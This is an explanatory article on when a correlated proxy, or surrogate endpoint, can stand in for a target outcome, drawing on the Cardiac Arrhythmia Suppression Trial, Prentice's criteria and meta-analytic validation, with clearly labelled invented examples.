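# When a Correlated Proxy Can Stand In for the Outcome That Matters

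## What does it mean for one measure to stand in for another?

People who judge whether a drug, a loan programme or a change to a website has worked often cannot measure the result they care about, called the *target outcome*, or cannot measure it before they have to decide. They instead judge by a *proxy*, a measure that usually changes with the target outcome.

Medical researchers call a proxy a *surrogate endpoint*. Between 17% and 78% of clinical trials use one as a primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition used, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people who write trial protocols (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024). The guideline defines a target outcome as one "of direct interest and relevance" to patients, clinicians and others with a stake in the trial. A surrogate endpoint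 instead measures something that researchers expect to predict the benefit or harm, based on epidemiological, biological or other evidence. Using a proxy therefore involves a prediction as well as a measurement, and the prediction can be wrong even when the measurement is perfect.

A measure is a proxy when someone uses it to judge something else. A private investor wants financial return for its own sake, but a development bank may use the same return as a proxy for new jobs. Medicine has in-between cases, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, call intermediate endpoints. For example, having fewer angina attacks is worthwhile even if the patient lives no longer. Lowering blood pressure, by contrast, brings a patient no immediate benefit, as Ellenberg pointed out in *Surrogate endpoints* (1993). Doctors lower it because trials have shown that this prevents heart attacks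 and strokes.

A proxy can also be an early measurement of the target itself. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, calls this an "autosurrogate". For example, a company might use a feature's effect on visits after one week to estimate its effect on visits much later. The participants thought that an autosurrogate is often hard to beat with more elaborate proxies.

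Evaluators turn to proxies for four reasons, which can overlap:

- The target comes late. A platform that cares about its daily users six months from now has seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to go on.
- The target costs too much to measure. A health system could assess every patient's medical needs in detail, but looks at what each patient's care costs instead.
- The target is rare. Any one traveller books a trip so seldom that a booking site has to look for other signs of intent.
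- The target is unobservable. Nobody has a full count of the crimes that released defendants commit, so people who evaluate courts' risk scores count re-arrests.

The health and crime examples come from *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The authors stress that the reason for using a proxy affects what an evaluator can check afterwards. If the target is delayed, the evaluator can compare the proxy with it once it arrives. If the target is expensive to measure, someone can still measure it more directly, which is how researchers discovered that health-care costs understate the needs of Black patients. If the target is unobservable, no such comparison is possible, and Liu and colleagues suggest indirect checks, such as whether a conclusion holds when a different proxy is used.

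### Four uses that need different evidence

An evaluator may use a proxy to rank cases, estimate the size of an effect, make a yes-or-no decision, or certify that something is safe or successful. The same proxy can be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another.

A proxy used for ranking only has to put cases in the right order, so overstating every case by the same amount does no harm. A more accurate measure can even rank cases worse. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, gives the example of a company choosing between two candidate metrics whose true strengths as proxies are 1.0 and 0.8. A biased method estimates them at 2.0 and 1.2 on average, an unbiased method gets both right on average, and the two methods are equally noisy. Because the bias widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.8, the unbiased method needs sixteen times as many past experiments to get the order right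 as often. The bias helps here only because it happens to favour the better candidate. In Provenzano's simulation, built on an archive of 262 real experiments, a method with almost no bias ordered pairs of candidates correctly about ten percentage points less often than the uncorrected method.

Someone who uses a proxy to estimate the size of an effect needs to know how much change in the target corresponds to a given change in the proxy, and how far off that figure may be. According to Weir and Taylor, a licensing agency mostly wants to know that a drug beats the comparison treatment, typically a placebo, while an insurer or public payer has to know by how much, because it must weigh the benefit against the price. In a comparison of 185 trials that they cite, trials that used proxies (surrogate endpoints) found treatment effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than those that used final outcomes.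 The two groups were different trials, so some of the gap may come from the treatments rather than the endpoints, but a payer who took the surrogate results at face value would risk overestimating the benefit.

A yes-or-no decision is less demanding than an estimate, since proxy and target only have to fall on the same side of the decision threshold. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Pinterest tried out badges, its daily users rose by 7% soon after the start and by 2.5% in the long run. The early figure was nearly three times the long-run effect, but it correctly indicated that badges bring users back. The same paper also describes a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments, in which the launch decision after two weeks would have agreed with the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two months is not very long, though, and Sigerson and colleagues note that agreement on decisions may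 be easier to achieve than accuracy.

Certifying is harder still, because the certifier also vouches for effects that the proxy was not chosen to track. For example, a drug can lower blood pressure but also damage the liver. Manyara and colleagues warn that trials with surrogate endpoints tend to be small and short, and so reveal little about harms. They want trial teams to consider collecting data on the target outcome, even with too few patients for a firm answer. Weir and Taylor recall earlier cases in which regulators licensed drugs based on a surrogate and the drugs later turned out to increase mortality.

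### Correlation in ten invented projects

Suppose a fund has invested the same amount in each of ten projects. It wants to create jobs, but the measure it has is financial return. The table below lists each project's yearly return, the number of jobs it created, and how a change the fund tried there affected both. The figures are made up, and whether returns track jobs in real development investments is a separate empirical question.

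| Project | Return (% a year) | Jobs created | Effect of the change on return (points) | Effect of the change on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 38 | +3 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 30 | −1 | +9 |
| C | 5 | 15 | +2 | −6 |
| D | 6 | 68 | 0 | −2 |
| E | 7 | 42 | +1 | +11 |
| F | 9 | 68 | −2 | +1 |
| G | 10 | 60 | +4 | −11 |
| H | 11 | 57 | +1 | −9 |
| I | 13 | 40 | 0 | +5 |
| J | 14 | 82 | +2 | +1 |

The *correlation coefficient*, r, measures how closely two columns of figures follow a straight line. For return and jobs, we multiply each project's difference from the average return (8%) by its difference from the average number of jobs (50), then average the products. Project J is 6 points above the average return and 32 jobs above the average number, so it contributes 192. Project D is below average on return but above average on jobs, and contributes −36. The average over all ten projects is 45.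 Dividing this by the standard deviations of both columns (3.87 and 19.4, roughly their typical distances from the average) removes the units and gives r = 0.60. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, with every point on a straight line at either extreme and no straight-line relation at 0.

Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, describe regression as a way to quantify the relationship between a response variable (here, jobs) and one or more explanatory variables (here, return). The *regression line* is the straight line that makes the squared errors in the predicted number of jobs add up to as little as possible. For this table it is:

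expected jobs = 26 + 3 × return

That line predicts 56 jobs for project G, which has a 10% return, and 65 for project I. Project G created 60 jobs, and project I created 40.

The square of the correlation, r², measures how much the line reduces the total squared error compared with using no proxy. A fund that ignored return would do best to guess 50 jobs for every project, and its squared errors would add up to 3,754. With the line, they add up to 2,404, which is 36% less, and 0.36 is 0.60 squared. Statisticians say that the proxy "explains" 36% of the variation in the target, but r² doesn't measure whether one causes the other.

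An evaluator cannot calculate the slope of the line from r alone. If every project had created half as many jobs, r would still be 0.60 and the ranking would not change, but the slope would drop from 3 jobs per point of return to 1.5. So a published correlation, however high, is not enough to estimate a project's jobs from its return.

### Unit-level and effect-level correlation

The 0.60 is a *unit-level correlation*, which measures how closely the proxy and target vary together across individual people, projects or systems. It describes the ten projects before anyone changed anything.

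Suppose that each project has many sites, and that the fund tested a different change in each project, such as new machines in one and staff training in another. It made the change at a randomly chosen half of the project's sites and compared them with the other half. The last two columns of the table show the differences, scaled up to the whole project. The correlation between those columns is the *effect-level correlation*, which measures how closely an intervention's effect on the proxy goes with its effect on the target, across many interventions. In these invented figures, it is −0.50. Projects with higher returns had more jobs, but the changes that raised returns tended to reduce jobs, most clearly at G, where the return rose by 4 points and 11 jobs were lost.

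Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, who write about cancer trials, use the terms "individual-level" and "trial-level" surrogacy. A doctor who wants a prognosis for the patient in front of her can work with the unit-level relation. A company that wants to know whether its drug's effect on a tumour foretells an effect on survival needs the effect-level one, and that is much more expensive to come by. Any series of patients will do for a unit-level correlation, whereas an effect-level correlation takes several randomised trials. One trial with a thousand patients yields a thousand points at the unit level and a single point at the effect level. (Neither correlation is the same as the surrogacy condition, under which the intervention tells an evaluator nothing more about the target once the proxy is known.)

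The largest online companies run more than 10,000 experiments a year, but few online companies have a large and representative stock of long-run experiments, according to Sigerson and colleagues. The three published archives whose size Provenzano could verify hold between 123 and 307 experiments. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), a paper from Google, defines a proxy's quality as the correlation between an experiment's estimated effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-term outcome. Provenzano repeats the standard worry that although clicks and purchases go together across users, a clickbait headline raises clicks and lowers purchases. It is unclear how common such reversals are. In Provenzano's own archive, the metrics most closely tied to the target across customers also tended to be the ones where experiments' effects on the metric tracked their effects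 on the target, with a rank correlation of 0.65 over 69 candidates. This is only one archive, and a different set of interventions could well show the opposite.

### Three threats

A correlation at any level is estimated from past cases, but an evaluator wants to apply it to new ones. This can go wrong if there are too few past cases, if the new case differs in kind from them, or if someone uses the proxy to select cases.

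With only ten projects, a conventional 95% interval for the unit-level correlation in the invented table runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the fund could not rule out that return and jobs are unrelated. Large archives can have the same problem. A few of Provenzano's 262 experiments dominate the calculation so much that, for the median candidate metric, the effective sample size is about ten. Small numbers are also a problem if the fund wants to judge just one or two projects, because errors like the 25 missing jobs at project I then have little chance to cancel out.

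A proxy's relation to the outcome may not hold in a new kind of case. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that a proxy performs well only among experiments of the same class, so a company that learned one from changes to notifications and applied it to a change in its ranking algorithm could get very misleading results. Buyse and colleagues have the same concern about a drug with a new mechanism of action.

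Selecting by a proxy makes it a less reliable guide to the outcome, even when the cases are many and familiar. If the fund keeps only the five projects with the highest returns, the correlation between return and jobs among them is 0.06, although no project has changed. Project managers who know that the fund selects by returns may also find ways to raise them that don't increase jobs. One workshop participant gave a similar example from an online product. In past experiments, engagement at 7 days correlated with engagement at 60 days, so a team tries to raise the 7-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days. Users come back on day seven because of the notification, and the team can no longer use the past experiments to predict how many will be there on day 60.

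## Why is a strong correlation not enough, and what condition would be?

In the invented fund, projects with higher returns had more jobs, but changes that raised returns tended to reduce jobs. Cardiologists saw a real reversal of this kind in the late 1980s, when they tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats and found that patients who took the drugs died more often.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

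Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with more of these beats die at about four times the rate of others, according to DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, adds that the beats predicted a higher risk regardless of how well the left ventricle pumped, so they weren't merely a sign of a weak heart. The link also made medical sense, because sudden death after a heart attack often results from a much more dangerous arrhythmia that also starts in the ventricles.

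Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively, and regulators had approved both for serious arrhythmias. Doctors widely believed the drugs would save lives, although no trial had shown this. The manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by a US government institute, began enrolling patients in June 1987. It took people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first tried each patient on one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine). Only patients who had at least 80% fewer extra beats on one of the drugs entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a matching placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of 2,309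 patients had met this requirement by March 1989. Every patient who received an active drug in the main trial had already had their extra beats suppressed by it, so the result could not be blamed on drugs that failed to change the proxy.

The investigators planned for 4,400 patients, hoped to detect a 30% drop in sudden deaths, and designed a statistical test only for benefit. The trial's independent safety board asked for a stricter standard of proof and added an advisory limit for harm, though DeMets and Friedman say its members did not expect to need it. In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, without knowing which group had the drug. These 22 deaths were about 5% of the deaths expected over the whole trial, so the board let it continue. By April 1989, 33 patients on encainide or flecainide had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest,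 against 9 on placebo, and the board stopped that part of the trial.

The final report came out in 1991, after late records had arrived. DeMets and Friedman reproduce its table of outcomes:

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from another heart problem | 17 | 5 |
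| Death from a cause outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |
| Of these, arrests that the patient survived | 7 | 1 |

Later accounts often report 63 and 26 deaths, but those figures include arrests that patients survived. Without them, there were 56 deaths (7.4%) and 25 deaths (3.4%).

Most of the excess deaths and cardiac arrests came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Maloney explains that an antiarrhythmic drug can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm. The trial did not establish that this happened. It also may not have been the only cause, since there were 17 deaths and arrests from other heart problems on the drugs, compared with 5 on placebo.

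Moricizine looked slightly favourable at first, and the board let the trial continue with that drug alone. This time the investigators also gave some patients a placebo in the two-week test period before the main study. In those two weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The board stopped the study before all of these deaths had been recorded.

### The reversal in numbers

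A made-up drug shows how extra beats can predict death correctly while a drug that removes them kills people. Suppose that 40% of patients have an arrhythmia without the drug and 10% have one with it. Without the drug, 10% of patients with an arrhythmia die, and 2% of the others. The drug also has a toxic effect unrelated to the arrhythmia, which adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. For 1,000 patients in each group:

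| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with arrhythmia | 400 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (10%) | 15 (15%) |
| Patients without arrhythmia | 600 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 12 (2%) | 63 (7%) |
| All deaths | 52 (5.2%) | 78 (7.8%) |

Arrhythmia predicts death in both groups. A doctor who looked only at patients on the drug would find that those with arrhythmia die at twice the rate of the rest, and might conclude that arrhythmia should be suppressed more aggressively. Yet although the drug cuts arrhythmia by three quarters, it raises deaths by half. Without the drug's toxic effect, 10 of the 100 patients with arrhythmia and 18 of the other 900 would die, or 2.8% overall.

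The change in the death rate has two parts:

change in deaths = change in arrhythmia × extra risk that goes with arrhythmia + direct effect of the drug

The drug's effect through arrhythmia is −30 points × 8%, or −2.4 points. Its direct harm adds 5 points, so the death rate rises by 2.6 points. Any direct harm above 2.4 points would make the drug raise the death rate overall, and no one could tell from the arrhythmia figures.

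If the link between arrhythmia and death were stronger, a treatment could do more direct harm and still reduce deaths. If 60% of patients with an arrhythmia died, instead of 10%, suppressing it would lower mortality by 17.4 percentage points, which would easily outweigh a direct harm of 5 points. A strong correlation therefore helps, but how strong it must be depends on the size of the direct effect, which the evaluator has usually not measured.

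### How strong would the correlations have to be?

There is a general answer for correlation coefficients. Let a be the correlation between receiving an intervention and the proxy, and let b be the correlation between the proxy and the target. Suppose that both are positive. The correlation between the intervention and the target then has to lie in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

We can see why by picturing each variable as an arrow, where the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Arrows that point the same way have a correlation of 1, and arrows at right angles have a correlation of 0. If the intervention's arrow is 30 degrees from the proxy's, and the proxy's is 40 degrees from the target's, the intervention's and target's arrows are at most 70 degrees apart, so their correlation must be positive. If the two angles add up to more than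 90 degrees, the correlation between the intervention and the target can be negative.

In terms of the correlations, a positive sign is guaranteed only if ab is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling a²b² leaves a simple rule:

a² + b² > 1

Two correlations of 0.7 fail this test because their squares add up to 0.98, which is less than 1, so the third correlation can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. Two correlations of 0.8 pass it, and the third must be at least 0.28.

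Most researchers would be delighted with a proxy that correlates at 0.7 with what they care about. The rule also makes a heavy demand on the intervention. In the invented fund, return and jobs correlate at 0.60, so a change would have to correlate at more than 0.80 with return before its effect on jobs was certain to be positive. In a trial with two equal groups, that means shifting the average return by about 2.7 times the standard deviation within each group, which would leave the two groups barely overlapping. For the invented drug, the correlation between taking it and being free of arrhythmia is 0.35, and between being free of arrhythmia and surviving it is 0.11. Those two figures allow a correlation between the drug and survival anywhere from −0.90 to 0.97. (It is in fact −0.05.)

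If the correlations fall short of the rule, they can't exclude a reversal on their own, though a reversal may still be unlikely. The evaluator also needs to know something about how the intervention works.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Fleming and DeMets collected cases in which a treatment's effect on a proxy had misled doctors about its effect on patients. They sorted the possible explanations into four causal patterns.

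The proxy may not be on the path from the disease to the outcome. For example, if an infection comes with a rash, a cream that clears up the rash doesn't treat the infection. Fleming and DeMets raised a similar concern about a trial that used biopsies to test whether finasteride prevented prostate cancer. About 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer without symptoms, but fewer than 3% develop a fatal one. A drug could therefore prevent many of the cancers that a biopsy finds without preventing any that would have harmed the patient.

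A disease may also affect the outcome through several paths, while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the proxy. The treatment then has a real benefit, but the proxy overstates it because the disease still acts through the other paths.

A treatment can also improve the outcome without changing the proxy, if it works through a path the proxy does not measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get severe infections because some of their immune cells cannot kill the microbes they engulf. Researchers planned to judge a drug, interferon-gamma, mainly by whether it restored this ability. Before the trial began, they lengthened it to count serious infections as well. The drug reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the proxies. Under the original plan for a shorter trial, the researchers would have rejected a treatment that works.

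Finally, a treatment may affect the outcome in ways unrelated to the disease, like the toxic effect of the invented drug. Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation for a proxy's failure, and also the most dangerous, because nobody is looking for such effects. In women with osteoporosis, fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo. The researchers concluded that the new bone was brittle. In 50 trials of ways to lower cholesterol, cholesterol levels fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality ended up 1% higher.

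Fleming and DeMets admit that they can only speculate about which pattern explains each case. They also looked specifically for failures, so their list can't show how often proxies fail, but one of their examples does give a rate. In 16 large AIDS trials, researchers had measured the effect of treatment on CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell that declines with the disease. The cell count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials where treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in 6 of the 8 trials where it did not. A good result on the proxy was therefore almost no help in judging whether the treatment had worked.

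### Prentice's criteria

All four patterns break the same condition, which Prentice (1989) had already stated mathematically in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He required only that a proxy correctly show whether the treatment has any effect on the target. He defined a proxy as valid if a test for "no effect on the proxy" is also a valid test for "no effect on the target".

That definition is hard to check directly, so Prentice derived criteria for it. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set them out as four conditions:

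- The treatment affects the target.
- The treatment affects the proxy.
- The proxy predicts the target.
- Once the proxy is known, the treatment tells nothing more about the target.

The last of these is the surrogacy condition. In the drug example, it requires that patients with an arrhythmia die at the same rate whether or not they took the drug, and that the same is true of patients without one.

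When the proxy and the target are both yes-or-no outcomes, a few lines of algebra prove that the criteria are enough. Let d₁ be the death rate among patients with an arrhythmia, and d₀ the death rate among patients without one. By the surrogacy condition, both rates are the same with and without the drug. Let p be the share of patients who have an arrhythmia with the drug, and q the share without it. Then:

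death rate with the drug = d₁p + d₀(1 − p) = d₀ + (d₁ − d₀)p

death rate without the drug = d₁q + d₀(1 − q) = d₀ + (d₁ − d₀)q

effect on deaths = (d₁ − d₀)(p − q)

Because the proxy predicts the target, d₁ − d₀ is not zero. The drug's effect on deaths is therefore zero exactly when p equals q, which is when the drug has no effect on arrhythmia. This satisfies Prentice's definition. An evaluator who knows d₁ and d₀ can also use the last line to work out the direction and size of the effect on deaths.

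Without its toxic effect, the invented drug meets all four conditions. The formula gives a change in deaths of (10% − 2%) × (10% − 40%), or −2.4 points, which matches the actual fall from 5.2% to 2.8%. With the toxic effect, the drug still meets the first three conditions because it affects deaths, it affects arrhythmia, and arrhythmia predicts death. It fails only the surrogacy condition, because the death rate on the drug is 15% instead of 10% among patients with an arrhythmia and 7% instead of 2% among the others. An evaluator who checked only the first three conditions and used the formula would predict 24 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the drug would cause 26 more.

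Prentice stressed that a proxy is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might serve as a proxy for heart disease in comparisons of drugs that lower blood pressure, but hardly in comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol. Cholesterol's value as a proxy also depends on the treatment. After the disappointing average over 50 trials, a Scandinavian trial found that simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

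The condition can also require a proxy to be defined both broadly and narrowly. Prentice discusses whether trials of breast cancer screening could count advanced cancers instead of deaths. Screening must make no difference to the death rate among women without a diagnosis of advanced cancer, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every cancer that might kill. It must also make no difference among women with such a diagnosis, so the definition has to be narrow enough to exclude cancers that are less deadly when doctors catch them early. It is not obvious that any single definition does both. Prentice suggests using several measurements together where one is not enough. The later surrogate index, which combines early measures into one prediction, also depends on the surrogacy condition.

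Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding proxies that meet the condition. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, a large American study, the treated group differed importantly from the control group in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. Prentice thought that lowering a risk factor may take a long time to help and may never undo the damage from earlier years. If so, two people with the same blood pressure today can face different risks because only one of them had high blood pressure before.

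### What the criteria do not guarantee

Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, objects that the surrogacy condition supports an inference in the wrong direction. If the condition holds and a treatment affects the target, the treatment must also affect the proxy. But an evaluator who sees an effect on the proxy wants to infer an effect on the target, and Berger shows that this does not follow from the condition alone.

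Suppose the chance of the target event at each level of the proxy is the same with or without treatment. If a yes-or-no proxy predicts the target, the proof shows that a treatment that changes the proxy must also change the target. For a proxy with three or more levels, this isn't guaranteed. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example in which the event happens to 20% of patients at the lowest level, 50% at the middle level and 80% at the highest, with or without treatment. Without treatment, 10%, 60% and 30% of patients are at the three levels. With treatment, 30%, 20% and 50% are. The treatment changes the proxy, and the proxy strongly predicts the target, but 56% of patients in each group have the event because the treatment moves some patients down from the middle level and others up.

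Prentice knew of such cases and excluded treatments whose effects cancel out exactly, a restriction he called typically innocuous. Exact cancellation must be rare, but the example still matters for anyone who measures a proxy on a scale. A treatment that helps some people and harms others can improve the average proxy score and worsen the target, even if the surrogacy condition holds perfectly. The evaluator needs to know how the whole distribution of proxy values changes and what the risk is at each level.

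### The trouble with testing for nothing

It is easy to show that a proxy predicts a target. The surrogacy condition is much harder to support, because it requires that treated and untreated patients with the same proxy value do not differ in the target. A clear difference means the proxy fails, but a study that finds none may simply have been too small.

Buyse and Molenberghs analyze a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with an eye disease that gradually destroys sight. The target outcome was losing at least three lines on a reading chart within a year, and the candidate proxy was losing at least two lines within six months. The proxy was closely related to the target. Of the patients who had lost two lines at six months, 80% had lost three by the end of the year, compared with 17% of the others. The drug turned out to be harmful, by about the same amount on both measures. At one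 year, 54% of treated patients had lost three lines, compared with 38% on placebo. At six months, 54% of treated patients had lost two lines, compared with 37% on placebo.

Their table can also be used to check the surrogacy condition directly. Among patients who had lost two lines at six months, the one-year loss rate was nearly the same with the drug (81%) as without it (79%). Among the others, it was 23% with the drug (9 of 40) and 14% without it (9 of 65). That difference may be a direct effect of the drug or just chance. The overall test found no significant remaining effect, but with so few patients this is weak evidence that there was none.

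Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin had proposed a way round this problem in 1992. Instead of asking whether any effect remains, they estimate the *proportion explained*, the share of the treatment's effect on the target that disappears once the analysis takes the proxy into account:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the proxy ÷ effect without adjusting)

If nothing remains after the adjustment, the proportion is 1. The three statisticians would accept a proxy if the lower end of the confidence interval was above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

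For the eye disease trial, the proportion explained is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. That interval includes 0 (a useless proxy), 1 (a perfect one), and values that make no sense as a proportion. Even with 1,900 patients and the same pattern of results, the interval would have run from 0.22 to 0.75. Freedman and his colleagues estimated that the treatment's effect on the target must be more than four times its standard error for the estimated proportion to be reasonably precise. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that a researcher with such clear evidence about the target hardly needs a proxy.

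The measure is also hard to interpret when direct and indirect effects oppose each other, which is when an evaluator most needs a warning. The invented drug raises deaths by 2.6 percentage points, and by 5 points after adjusting for arrhythmia. On this scale, the proportion explained is 1 − 5/2.6, or −0.92. The negative value does show that something is wrong, but it is not a share of anything. Buyse and Molenberghs preferred to report two figures: the ratio of the treatment's effects on target and proxy, and the association between target and proxy within treatment groups. They recommended estimating both from several trials together.

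### When something else drives both proxy and target

A larger trial would narrow the intervals, but it would not make treated and untreated patients with the same proxy value alike. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but the treatment then changes which patients have which value.

Suppose that a different drug has no toxic effect and saves lives only by suppressing arrhythmia. Half the patients have severe heart damage that nobody has measured. The damage makes arrhythmia more common and separately adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death. As before, the risk is 2% for a patient with neither problem, and arrhythmia adds 8 points. Without the drug, 60% of patients with damaged hearts and 20% of the others have an arrhythmia. With the drug, those rates fall to 20% and zero. The overall arrhythmia rate therefore drops from 40% to 10%, and deaths drop from 102 to 78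 per 1,000.

This drug works entirely through the proxy, yet the proxy fails Prentice's test. Among patients with an arrhythmia, 20% die with the drug and 17.5% without it. Among the rest, 6.4% die with the drug and 5.3% without it. The drug appears harmful in both groups because it changes which patients are in them. Patients who still have an arrhythmia despite the drug all have damaged hearts, while some untreated patients with an arrhythmia have sound hearts. The drug also suppresses the arrhythmia of many patients with damaged hearts, which increases their share of the group without an arrhythmia.

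A hidden factor can also conceal a real harm if it makes arrhythmia more likely but death less likely. Researchers can adjust for every common cause they have measured, and a cardiologist would measure heart damage, but no trial can show that they have measured every common cause.

### Sorting patients by how they would respond

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed an alternative called *principal stratification*, which avoids comparing patients by a proxy value that the treatment has already changed. It groups patients by what their proxy would be under each treatment. Some patients would have an arrhythmia with or without the drug, some would never have one, some would have one only without the drug, and some only with it. A patient's group doesn't depend on which treatment she gets, so it is fair to compare treated and untreated patients within a group.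 Frangakis and Rubin consider a proxy sound if the treatment has no effect on the target among patients whose proxy it would not change.

Nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug at the same time. If a patient takes the drug and has no arrhythmia, the drug may have prevented one, or the patient might not have had one anyway. Analysts therefore add assumptions, often that the treatment never worsens the proxy, which here means that the drug never causes an arrhythmia. CAST's designers did not assume this, since they excluded patients whose arrhythmias increased on the drugs.

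Even with that assumption, the data may not be enough to decide. In the toxic drug example, the assumption implies that of 1,000 patients, 100 would have an arrhythmia either way, 300 would have one only without the drug, and 600 would never have one. The table below gives two accounts of who dies, and both match every figure in the earlier table.

| Patients | Number | Deaths without → with the drug, first account | Deaths without → with the drug, second account |
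|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia either way | 100 | 10 → 15 | 15 → 15 |
| Arrhythmia only without the drug | 300 | 30 → 21 | 25 → 51 |
| Never an arrhythmia | 600 | 12 → 42 | 12 → 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 52 → 78 | 52 → 78 |

In the first account, the drug adds 5 points to everyone's risk, as in the original example. It helps the patients whose arrhythmia it suppresses but kills many of those who never had an arrhythmia, so arrhythmia fails Frangakis and Rubin's test. In the second, the drug affects only the patients whose arrhythmia it suppresses, so arrhythmia passes. A larger trial could not distinguish the two accounts because its totals would be the same under both. The drug kills 26 people per 1,000 in both accounts, so a drug can improve a proxy that passes this test and still increase deaths.

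Doctors in CAST recorded each patient's extra beats before treatment and again on the drug, so they came unusually close to observing the same patient's beats both with and without the drug, which is normally impossible. They admitted only patients whose beats the drug suppressed. If the beats would otherwise have continued, nearly everyone in the main trial belonged in the second row of the table, where suppression should have done the most good. Patients given encainide or flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those given placebo.

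## How is a proxy tested against past cases?

A single trial gives one effect on the proxy and one on the target, which isn't enough to tell whether the next trial will show the same relation. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) compares relying on one trial to fitting a regression line to one point. The usual remedy is to collect many trials that measured both outcomes, as *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) proposed.

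### From many trials to one prediction

For each past trial, the evaluator first estimates the treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the target. She then treats each trial as one point and fits a line that predicts the effect on the target from the effect on the proxy.

The invented fund has already done the first stage, because it tested a different change in each of its ten projects and recorded the effects on return and jobs. The second stage gives this line:

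expected effect on jobs = 2 − 2 × effect on return

The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in target effects that the line accounts for. With a single proxy, it is the square of the effect-level correlation, so the fund's correlation of −0.50 gives an R² of 0.25. A correlation of +0.50 would give the same R², so an evaluator also has to check whether the slope is positive or negative.

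Suppose the fund now tests an eleventh change, which raises the return by 4 points. The line predicts a loss of 6 jobs. The *prediction interval*, the range that should contain the new change's effect on jobs 95% of the time, runs from a loss of 24 jobs to a gain of 12, so the fund has learned very little about jobs from the return. More past tests would narrow the interval, but if the scatter around the line stayed the same, even thousands of them would leave about 13 jobs on either side of the prediction.

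The original version of the method fits both stages in one joint model. According to Weir and Taylor, this was so hard to compute that the two-stage version became preferable.

The method does not require the surrogacy condition to hold. If every treatment does the same amount of direct harm, the whole line shifts down and the predictions remain correct. If direct effects vary unpredictably between treatments, they add scatter around the line and lower R². A high R² is therefore useful for prediction, but it does not guarantee that the treatment works through the proxy, as Buyse and colleagues point out in their 2022 review.

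The method can also produce an estimate when the proportion explained is too imprecise to be useful. Molenberghs describes data on advanced colorectal cancer in which the treatment had no detectable overall effect on either *progression-free survival* (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) or overall survival. The confidence interval for the proportion explained ran from −4.97 to 5.99. The treatment's effects still varied between the smaller units that made up the data, and comparing those units gave a trial-level R² of 0.57, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.72.

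The result can depend on how researchers record the outcomes. In the eye disease trial from the previous section, if they treat each of the 36 centres as a small trial, R² is 0.69 with the full vision scores but 0.38 with yes-or-no outcomes. Each centre had only 2 to 18 patients, so each centre's estimated effects were very rough.

### The surrogate threshold effect

There is no obvious minimum for an acceptable R². Weir and Taylor note that some bodies, including Germany's institute for assessing health care, have proposed fixed cut-offs, but they think context should matter too. A more practical measure is the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a non-zero effect on the target.

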